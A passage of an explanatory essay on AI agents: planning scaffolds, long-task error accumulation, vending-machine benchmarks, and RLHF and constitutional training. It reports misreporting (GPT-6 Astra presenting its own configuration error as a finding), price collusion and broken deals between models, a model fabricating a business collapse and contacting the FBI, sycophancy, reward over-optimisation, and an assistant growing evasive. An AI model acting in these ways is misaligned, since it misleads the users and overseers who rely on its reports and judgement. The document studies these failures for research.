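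Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, again excluding the faulty runs. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on the scaffold the most.

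The same scaffold could help one model and harm another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the harder questions when it wrote the whole plan first, which was the best result on those questions and had the lowest cost per correct answer. With that scaffold, Haiku got only 23% of the easier questions right. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with all three scaffolds, and its scores on the harder questions varied by only 6 points.

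The experiment probably overstates how much planning helps in ordinary use. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they think at length before answering, so a planning step may have replaced thinking they would normally do. Unlike the agents with planners, the ReAct agents also had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor. The two scaffolds with planners had the same tools, and Starace's statistical analysis found that Opus benefited about equally from both scaffolds.

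Another comparison, published in February 2026 by METR, found no benefit from specialised coding scaffolds. METR tests how well AI agents work on their own. It estimates an agent's "time horizon", roughly the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It compared its own general scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding products each optimised by its developer for that company's own models. Both products prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

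METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, METR's more complicated scaffold, in only 14.5%. Before each Triframe action, one model call gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex differ from METR's scaffolds in much more than their to-do lists, and people normally use them interactively, so this is only indirect evidence about plans.

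METR also noticed one way a plan can do harm. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code and found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, but submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggested that the model may tend to tick items off a list and avoid unticking them. This is a single run, but it resembles the robot that had to finish walking to the wrong door.

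### Formal planning problems

Web and software tasks mix planning with reading pages and editing files, so a failure may have little to do with the plan. Formal planning problems remove most of this difficulty. The model receives a complete PDDL description of the starting situation, the actions and the goal, and a program checks its answer.

Language models did badly on such problems for years, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that this had changed. They created 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition and gave the models no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per problem. The models produced several correct plans of more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5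 had 1,729.

The researchers replaced every name with a random string to check whether the models relied on familiar words. The number of problems GPT-5 solved fell to 152, but Gemini still solved 231. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped it there. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

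In the blocks domain, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This method makes Sussman's three-block problem easy, because the agent never has to take apart something it has built. It adds some unnecessary moves when part of a tower is already correct. Any valid plan passed the tests, but conventional planners remain far better at finding the shortest one. They run on a single processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips.

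This is good evidence that strong models can write long, correct plans when they know exactly what each action does and what counts as success. So when such a model gains little from a written plan on a website or in unfamiliar code, poor planning is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the model doesn't yet know how the site or the code behaves.

Smaller models have a more basic weakness in identifying subgoals. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions covering eight planning skills. Larger models, and models that reasoned step by step, were better at working out whether an action was possible and what it would change. But neither size nor reasoning helped much with questions about which situations the agent could ever reach, or which facts must become true in every successful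 plan. The latter facts, called landmarks, make natural subgoals, so the models were weak at a skill that decomposition needs.

Huang and colleagues also gave the models files for recording the situations they had visited, the dead ends, and the options still to explore. Seven of the eight models that could use these files were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

A scaffold can help more if it changes how the model solves the problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system of agents that plans using a PDDL description. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four test sets and more than 90% in the fourth with this system, but did much worse without it. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without it.

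### Dividing a task among several agents

An orchestrator literally splits a task into parts for its workers, and the results depend on whether those parts are independent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same.

On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent in relative terms (a success rate of 30% would become 54%). On a game-based planning task, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Helmert's postal problem likewise became hard to split once the truck depended on a parcel.

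Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in results. On their measure, errors grew about 17-fold when agents worked independently and nobody reviewed their results, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work.

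Many other studies compare a team with one agent that gets a single try, which gives the team more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, gave both the same amount of thinking on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent did as well as the teams or better. They argue that a summary passed from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, and may leave something out. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent has so much to read that it stops using all of it well.

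*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this trade-off. An agent becomes more likely to fail at each step as its record of the task grows, but each handoff to a fresh agent also adds risk. Suppose a fresh agent fails at 1% of steps and an agent with a crowded record fails at 5%. In the simplest version of the model, handing over is better on a long enough task if each handoff adds less than four percentage points of risk. If it adds more, a single agent is better however long the task is.

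Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of agent teams. On average, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than a single model that had several tries or a similar budget. In one of the studies, a model answered 67.0% of questions correctly with one try. Five agents that debated their answers got 71.5%, but a vote among five separate answers got 74.7%. Most of the teams in the review debated the same question, so these results provide little evidence about teams that divide a task into parts.

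Two other experiments are closer to that question. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, and allowed both the same number of model calls. After automatic tuning, the single agent succeeded on 75.4% of tasks and the team on 76.9%, a difference chance could easily explain. Tuning only the planner gave no clear gain over the untuned system. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents that write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. With Gemini 3, splitting the proof into subgoals for several agents worked much better than using one agent, but with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models it worked worse.

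### Will better models need less scaffolding?

Some developers think that scaffolds should become simpler as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that a scaffold's assumptions about what the model can't do go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish tasks too early when it detected that its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers made the scaffold clear the context and start afresh. They say the assumption behind this fix needed questioning when Claude Opus 4.5 arrived. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the same argument.

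METR's results partly support this view, because Claude Code had no measurable advantage over a simple loop with Opus 4.5. Starace's results don't support it, because on the harder questions Opus 4.7 gained more from a structured scaffold than weaker Claude models did. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in how well agents perform for their price than the choice of model did, and that the same scaffold could help some models and hinder others.

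A scaffold's value may depend on how much the model still gets wrong rather than on its general strength, which would explain much of the disagreement. Opus 4.7 answered 83% of the easier GAIA questions correctly with plain ReAct, and adding a planner didn't help. It had plenty of room to improve on the harder questions. Gemini 3 Flash, already at 97%, gained nothing from the PDDL system. If this explanation is right, developers will be able to remove scaffolding for tasks that models have mastered but will still want it for harder ones. METR's result doesn't fully fit, because both of its models failed many of the longer tasks and still didn't benefit from the specialised scaffolds.

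The kind of help a scaffold gives also matters. A strong model can write its own list of steps, so a scaffold that asks for one adds little. Judging its own work impartially is harder for a model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes a scaffold for building applications over several hours, with separate agents to plan, build and evaluate. Anthropic wrote in a post on the design that a model tends to judge models' work leniently, even when it acts as a separate evaluator. But its engineers found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

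One of the first uses was designing how web pages look, which has no exact test of success. On its own, Claude tended to produce functional but dull pages. The engineer who built the scaffold wrote grading criteria for the evaluator, while accepting that no score could fully capture taste. The criteria gave the builder agent a definite goal, which a longer list of steps would not have done.

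## Do agents fail because goals are broad or because tasks are long?

Broad goals usually come with long tasks. An agent that spends hours building an application has many chances to make a mistake and no exact test of whether the application is good, so either could explain a disappointing result. Agents have failed at long tasks that do have an exact score, in ways unrelated to vagueness. The evidence about breadth is weaker, partly because researchers need a score to compare agents and so tend to choose goals that have one.

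### How small errors add up

The argument for planning at several levels relied on errors accumulating. An agent that is 99% accurate per step and can't recover from mistakes gets through 100 steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation around to ask how long a task an agent can complete with a given chance of success. If p is the accuracy per step and s is the chance of success, the length is approximately ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, this gives:

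| Accuracy per step | Approximate number of steps |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 3 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task it can complete, but a test of single steps shows only a one-point gain. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

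The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects an error. If errors come in clusters, the formula underestimates how often the agent completes long tasks. For example, an agent that got every step wrong on one task in a hundred and every step right on the rest would also average 99% per step, but it would complete 99% of its tasks regardless of their length.

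Fixing errors makes an even bigger practical difference. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an error unfixed, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But some errors, such as paying for the wrong fare, may be impossible to undo.

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, and broad goals may make errors harder to notice. An agent can check a total by adding the numbers again, but it has no comparable way to find out that a report emphasises the wrong result. If agents repair fewer errors when a goal has no test, long tasks with broad goals should be especially difficult. This follows from the arithmetic, but measuring the size of the effect would take an experiment.

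### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested task length separately from planning. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. If "apple" was 37 and "chair" was −12, the total after those two words would be 25. The words served as the plan, so the model never had to decide what to do next.

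The models were from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But the best, Qwen3-32B, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, these models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record alone caused some of the decline. Inserting wrong answers reduced accuracy further, and the drop grew with the number of errors. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, a long, correct record had almost no effect on accuracy, but errors in the record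 still reduced it.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Telling the models to check their answers didn't completely solve the problem. Removing earlier turns from the record reduced it, which supports the common practice of restarting an agent with a clean context.

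Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. In their written reasoning, they worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six without reasoning. GPT-5, with reasoning, managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in every 10,000 steps.

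The experiment used 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than most real work. It also didn't measure how models perform when they can choose among several correct plans or undo mistakes, as real tasks often allow. But it shows that length alone can make a model fail, even when the plan and the test are both perfect. This helps explain why the agents Oota and colleagues studied kept to long plans less often than short ones.

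### Running a vending machine

A business simulation is closer to ordinary work and still has an exact score. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) had language-model agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, and instruct a second agent that could fill the machine and collect the cash. Its score was its net worth at the end, including unsold stock at cost price.

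None of these jobs is difficult, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The model could process only the most recent 30,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) and could keep notes in a set of databases.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model failed badly in some runs.

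In Sonnet's shortest run, the model acted as if an order had arrived before it had, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It also treated ten days without sales as the end of the business, when the rule was ten days without paying the $2 fee. It emailed nonexistent executives about an imminent collapse, then announced that the business had closed. When the fee kept being deducted from the account, the model tried to contact the FBI.

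Here the model made one false assumption, took actions that made sense only if it was true, and then used the record of those actions to decide what to do next. This doesn't look much like the steady accumulation of small errors in the formula. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when a run failed and when the model's context filled up, so lack of memory is not an obvious explanation. An unclear goal wasn't the cause, because the goal was a bank balance, which needs no interpretation.

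Agents have since become much better at long runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) describes a coding task on which an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention. (The best model in that set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of them, so being able to continue for weeks doesn't guarantee a correct result.)

The vending test has become harder too. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, which created it, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and the best models make only a small fraction of that. The estimate does not come from a person actually running the machine for a year.

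*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. In that test, three models ran competing machines on the same street and could email one another. They started to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested. Competition usually lowers prices, so we can't compare $11,182 directly with the estimate for a machine with no rivals.

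*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a larger business to run for 180 days, with 20 machines, one warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products. The simulated customers are based on real sales records. Orders take three days to arrive, and stock expires after 30 or 90 days. Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. An agent that restocks too often wastes money on visits, and one that fills the warehouse to avoid running out pays for storage and may have to throw away expired stock.

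Four of the five agents earned less than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. The agents used recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, at their highest reasoning settings. The program ran for the same 180 days, so at least one method could handle a task of that length. Length could still have hurt the language models in ways that don't affect a simple program, such as by filling their records with bad decisions. But Shi and colleagues point to other difficulties. The agents tried impossible actions, tied up money in stock, and often failed to turn feedback about sales into better rules for the following weeks.

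An agent can carry out each step correctly and still do badly over a long run because it doesn't learn what works. In AutoVend, the agent never sees how many customers left because a product was out of stock, and it sees how price affects sales only if it tries other prices. This is a third possible cause of failure, besides small errors and an unclear goal.

### Breaking down "win the most money"

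Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SELFGOAL*, built a scaffold for agents pursuing what they call high-level goals, such as winning the most money in an auction. The scaffold keeps a tree of subgoals, with the main goal at the root, and extends it during the task. At each turn, the model selects the subgoals that seem most useful in the current situation, acts with them in its prompt, and then breaks them into more specific ones based on what happened. The scaffold discards new subgoals that are too similar to existing ones.

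In the auction, four bidders with $20,000 each compete for 15 items. "Bid on the most expensive item" might be a reasonable subgoal at first, but it is useless once a bidder has little money left. An agent that writes all its subgoals in advance may keep following it, whereas SelfGoal can switch to another, such as "watch for bargains".

Yang and colleagues tested SelfGoal on the auction and three other games. In one, players guess a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average guess. In another, two players divide a set of items that they value differently and try to make their profits as equal as possible. The last is a game about contributing to a shared pot. They compared SelfGoal with ReAct and three other existing designs:

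- ADAPT, which splits a task further when the model can't carry it out.
- Reflexion, which has the model review failed attempts and try again.
- CLIN, which records lessons about what leads to what.

SelfGoal had the best score in 26 of the 28 combinations of game and model, though some of the differences were tiny. In the auction, where players are rated by their results against one another, GPT-4 scored 39.02 with SelfGoal and 38.98 with CLIN. GPT-3.5 gained more, scoring 27.40 with SelfGoal and 22.85 with the next best design.

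Extra computation doesn't seem to fully explain SelfGoal's success. SelfGoal used about five times as much computation as the baseline, but when Yang and colleagues tried a smaller version that split each subgoal into only two, it used less than ADAPT and still did better. Too much detail was harmful because the tree filled up with nearly identical subgoals, which crowded out other useful ones.

These results suggest that an agent benefits from revising its subgoals as it learns about the situation, at least with models from 2023 and 2024. They are much less informative about broad goals, because Yang and colleagues chose a numerical score for each game in advance.

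The game with the shared pot shows how much can depend on that choice. Each of five players starts with ten tokens and decides how many to put in the pot. The game doubles the total and divides it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they put in. The players all finish with 20 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with ten if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all ten while the others contribute everything finishes with 26.

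Yang and colleagues scored low contributions as better because contributing nothing is the most profitable choice for each player. Five agents running on GPT-4 contributed about 20% of their tokens with ReAct and 12% with SelfGoal, so SelfGoal scored better even though the group finished with fewer tokens. Someone who asked five agents to "do well in this game" might have wanted them to contribute more. The experiment measured how well agents pursued one interpretation of success, but did not test how they would choose one.

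Yang and colleagues also tried SelfGoal in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks with definite goals such as finding a fruit. They grouped the tasks by how many actions an ideal solver needs:

| Model and method | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 28.47 | 15.71 | 2.94 |
| GPT-3.5 with SelfGoal | 29.67 | 21.85 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.61 | 26.72 | 10.70 |
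| GPT-4o-mini with SelfGoal | 31.00 | 31.50 | 15.14 |

All these goals are definite, so breadth can't easily explain why GPT-3.5's score fell from 28 to 3, though long tasks may differ from short ones in other ways, such as how much science they require. SelfGoal barely helped on short tasks and helped more on medium and long ones, so its benefit may come mostly from keeping an agent on track during a long task, even though it was designed for high-level goals.

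### Agents that choose their own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) also removed the score. They put a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in a ReAct loop and instructed it to propose a task, solve it, and choose what to save in a file for later use. They ran it repeatedly with no task from a user.

The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them badly. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and a temperature converter, all common exercises in programming lessons. It also wrote several programs to check for perfect and square numbers.

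The agent repeated some tasks in the next run because it hadn't recorded finishing them, or had recorded the answer without the question. It proposed the most varied tasks when Nachkov and colleagues prompted it to record the task, what it did and the outcome together. Feedback from a person also improved its choices, but the agent didn't save the feedback, so the improvement soon disappeared. Better records wouldn't by themselves have given the agent a reason to prefer one new task over another, which it lacked because it had no goal test.

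Nachkov and colleagues also gave the agent tasks of their own. It reliably followed long, detailed instructions, even when these involved several files. But it failed on deliberately ambiguous tasks, sometimes because it gave up early and sometimes because it didn't look around enough to work out what the request meant.

This is the most direct sign in these studies that an agent that can handle a long request can still fail on an unclear one. But the clear and ambiguous requests were for different tasks, the observations were reported without success rates, and Qwen3-4B was a very small model. Nachkov and colleagues argue that it had probably never learned to generate tasks in training, and that further training could teach it to.

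A much stronger model can do well with a broad request. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to create "the most impressive thing" he could share with his newsletter readers. The model produced a video with a twist ending from this one prompt, and Mollick thought it showed the creativity and judgement of a human expert. His prompt did include some criteria, saying that the result should fit in a post, grab people quickly and show a range of abilities. This is a single example that Mollick chose to publish, but it shows that an agent can do something useful with a goal that has no exact test.

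### Proofs and professional work

The most striking AI successes of 2026 came on very hard problems whose solutions can be checked with certainty. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem must grow exponentially with its size. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the result came with a proof that a program called Lean can check line by line.

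A perfect test helps because the agent can make many attempts and keep only one that works. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. Research reports have no such checker, so finding the best of 500 requires much of the same judgement as writing it.

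Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Its researchers graded the results with rubrics based on what they expect from employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

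Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic it designed, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer produced a simple chart. The model's mistake looks like a failure of judgement, because the model had to work out from examples what makes a graphic clear.

Another failure looks more like an ordinary mistake. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The limit was easy to check, but nothing in the task made the agent check it, so an early error became the main conclusion.

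None of the six models Epoch tested in November met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two do about equally well on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which matters for the argument about repairs because an agent that overrates its work is less likely to revise it.

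AI can do some work that needs judgement, as well as work with an exact test. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

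Agents have improved very quickly on work that people have to judge, although Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the early failures on the index were work below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Agents could fix many of the incomplete results just by carrying out long tasks more reliably. Freelance projects also come with a brief, in which the client has already specified part of the goal.

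### What a controlled test would need

The contrast between proofs and Epoch's work suggests that breadth matters, but the two differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. We hear about the proofs that succeeded, whereas Epoch averaged its results over every task. Some of the proofs came from models that the public can't use, and their developers may have spent far more on computation. A model writing a proof can also draw on a huge published literature, while much of what makes a good Epoch graphic lies in the unwritten habits of a few employees. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index doesn't isolate the effect of breadth either, because newer models differ from older ones in almost every respect.

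An experimenter could separate the two causes by keeping the model, tools and task the same and changing only how fully the request states the goal. One group of agents might receive "reach Tokyo by Tuesday night, on a refundable fare, for under $1,200". Another would receive the original message from the traveller whose father is having an operation. The experimenter would grade both groups with the same checklist, then repeat the comparison with a longer task that also included hotels, trains and a month of schedule changes.

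If length were the whole problem, agents would do worse on longer tasks however the goal was worded. If a broad goal only added one difficult decision at the start, it would lower the success rate by roughly the same proportion in short and long tasks. But if a clear goal helps agents notice and repair their errors, the gap between clear and broad goals should widen as tasks get longer. For example, if clear instructions raised the effective accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of success would rise from 90% to 99% on a ten-step task, and from 37% to 90% on a 100-step task.

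Even this test wouldn't isolate the effect of a less definite goal, because a shorter request also leaves out information. An agent might fail only because it couldn't have known about the budget. The experimenter could let the agent ask questions and count how often it asked the right ones. But a traveller with a checklist already has a goal test, even if the agent can't see it. Many people who ask for help have no checklist and find out what they want only when they see what is possible, so the experimenter would have nothing fixed to grade against.

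## How does a model learn to follow a goal as broad as "be helpful"?

People can often say which of two answers is more helpful even if they couldn't write a checklist for helpfulness. Developers of language models therefore collect judgements about particular answers, turn them into a numerical reward, and train the model to write answers that earn more of it. They don't give the model "be helpful" as a goal and leave it to derive a plan. This training has produced assistants that many people find useful, although the reward is only a proxy for helpfulness.

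### From comparisons to habits

Training starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text. Developers give it a question, have it write two answers, and ask a person which is better. Suppose the question comes from the traveller whose father is having an operation in Tokyo on Wednesday morning. Answer A recommends Monday's flight and asks whether the traveller can spend more than the $900 budget. Answer B recommends Tuesday's flight, which is cheaper but lands after the operation, so most people would choose A.

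Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which gives any answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance that a person chooses answer A over answer B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1, and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Each recorded choice raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other, and the change is largest when the prediction was badly wrong.

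In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This training produces a policy. The reward model normally doesn't run when a traveller later uses the assistant.

The words "be helpful" may appear in the instructions to the people who compare answers, but nothing in this process requires the assistant to derive steps from them. It may still write an explicit plan for booking the flight, but its habit of asking about the budget first comes from this training. (Whether training also gives a model one overall goal is a separate question.)

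A reward model, like the comparisons it learns from, doesn't determine when an answer is good enough. Adding 10 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

### When people prefer flattery

A reward model learns to predict which answers people choose, and people sometimes choose an answer for a bad reason. Suppose two answers give the same advice, but one also praises the traveller's devotion, and people choose that one 60% of the time. To match this rate, the reward model has to score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The policy can gain this small advantage on every question by adding praise, whereas giving better advice may require knowledge it doesn't have.

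In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it in ChatGPT and restored the earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the withdrawn version as overly flattering or agreeable. The company planned to change how it collected feedback and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which suggests that quick approval had counted for too much. Long-term satisfaction should be a better measure, but it is harder to collect because someone who gets bad advice may not learn that it was bad for months, and may never connect the result with the advice.

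More training against the same reward model can make such problems worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues, who used a "gold" reward model to stand in for the true goal. Past a certain point, training that raised the learned reward lowered the gold reward. A common remedy is to combine several reward models, so that the quirks of any one have less effect.

### One principle or many

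Human comparisons are slow to collect and don't state the standard used to judge the answers. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model makes some of the comparisons by applying written principles. It receives a question, two answers and a principle, such as a request to pick the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. If it gives answer A a probability of 80%, developers train the preference model towards scoring A higher than B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before. The assistant being trained never has to reason from the principle itself.

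*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how detailed the principles have to be by comparing two sets. One had 20 specific principles, four for each of five worrying traits, such as stating a desire for power or self-preservation. The other had nine wordings of a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". In the cleanest comparison, two preference models learned from the same questions and pairs of answers, and only the principles differed.

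Kundu and colleagues built preference models with between 6.4 billion and 175 billion parameters and tested each on nine sets of questions, in which one answer expressed a worrying trait and another didn't. At the largest size, the general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones for some traits. It did poorly on insistence on a personal identity, which has a less obvious connection with the good of humanity. On that trait, the model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The general principle was not effective on these tests in smaller models, including one with 52 billion parameters.

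In another test, preference models had to pick the less harmful of two answers in 500 cases where four people had agreed on which it was. The largest model trained on the general principle did better than one trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The general principle, to do "what's best for humanity," was much less successful at teaching an assistant to help. When Kundu and colleagues used it as the only source of reward, the assistant became steadily less helpful, and after about 250 training steps it grew evasive. In one typical answer, it said it wasn't designed to advise on complex questions and recommended human experts. When they mixed in an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness, the assistant became as helpful as one trained with a conventional, more specific constitution, and nearly as harmless.

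These were 2023 models, and most of the tests measured what models said about themselves, which may differ from what an agent would do. Kundu and colleagues also saw a potentially huge problem in letting an AI system interpret the principle, because its interpretation depends in complicated ways on its training text and is likely to vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before people start using the model. A short principle still has to be made specific, and the judging model does this in a way that nobody has written down.

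### Rules and judgement

The two companies' current documents give models much more than one sentence of guidance, but they don't include a rule for every situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly relies on good judgement rather than clear rules and decision procedures. It sets out factors for the model to weigh and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. According to The Decoder, the previous constitution was basically a list of principles, and Anthropic concluded that models also needed to understand why certain behaviour matters.

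A few hard constraints remain, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution in training to create training data and rank answers. A written value can therefore affect behaviour without the model looking it up each time.

The travel example shows the trade-off. The rule "always ask before paying" is predictable and simple to check, but it works badly if the traveller has written "book anything that gets me there" and then boarded a train with no signal, while the last seat is about to sell. A model with good judgement would buy the ticket, but one with poor judgement might buy a ticket when it shouldn't.

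OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone wouldn't let a model work everything out from "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but it doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. If that were the only rule, people would also have nothing definite to debate. OpenAI states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue autonomously, which is a direct rejection of planning from the broadest goal.

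The models are supposed to follow a chain of command instead. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions in five levels, from highest to lowest: root rules that nobody can override in a conversation, instructions in OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that the context can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI explained that a model could in theory derive some of these defaults from higher principles, but that doing so during a conversation is impractical and makes its behaviour less predictable.

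Under a September 2025 change to the Spec, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent should act only within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including on subgoals and costs, and should prefer reversible actions. An agent helping the traveller could therefore compare fares freely, but would need some form of agreement before buying a non-refundable ticket.

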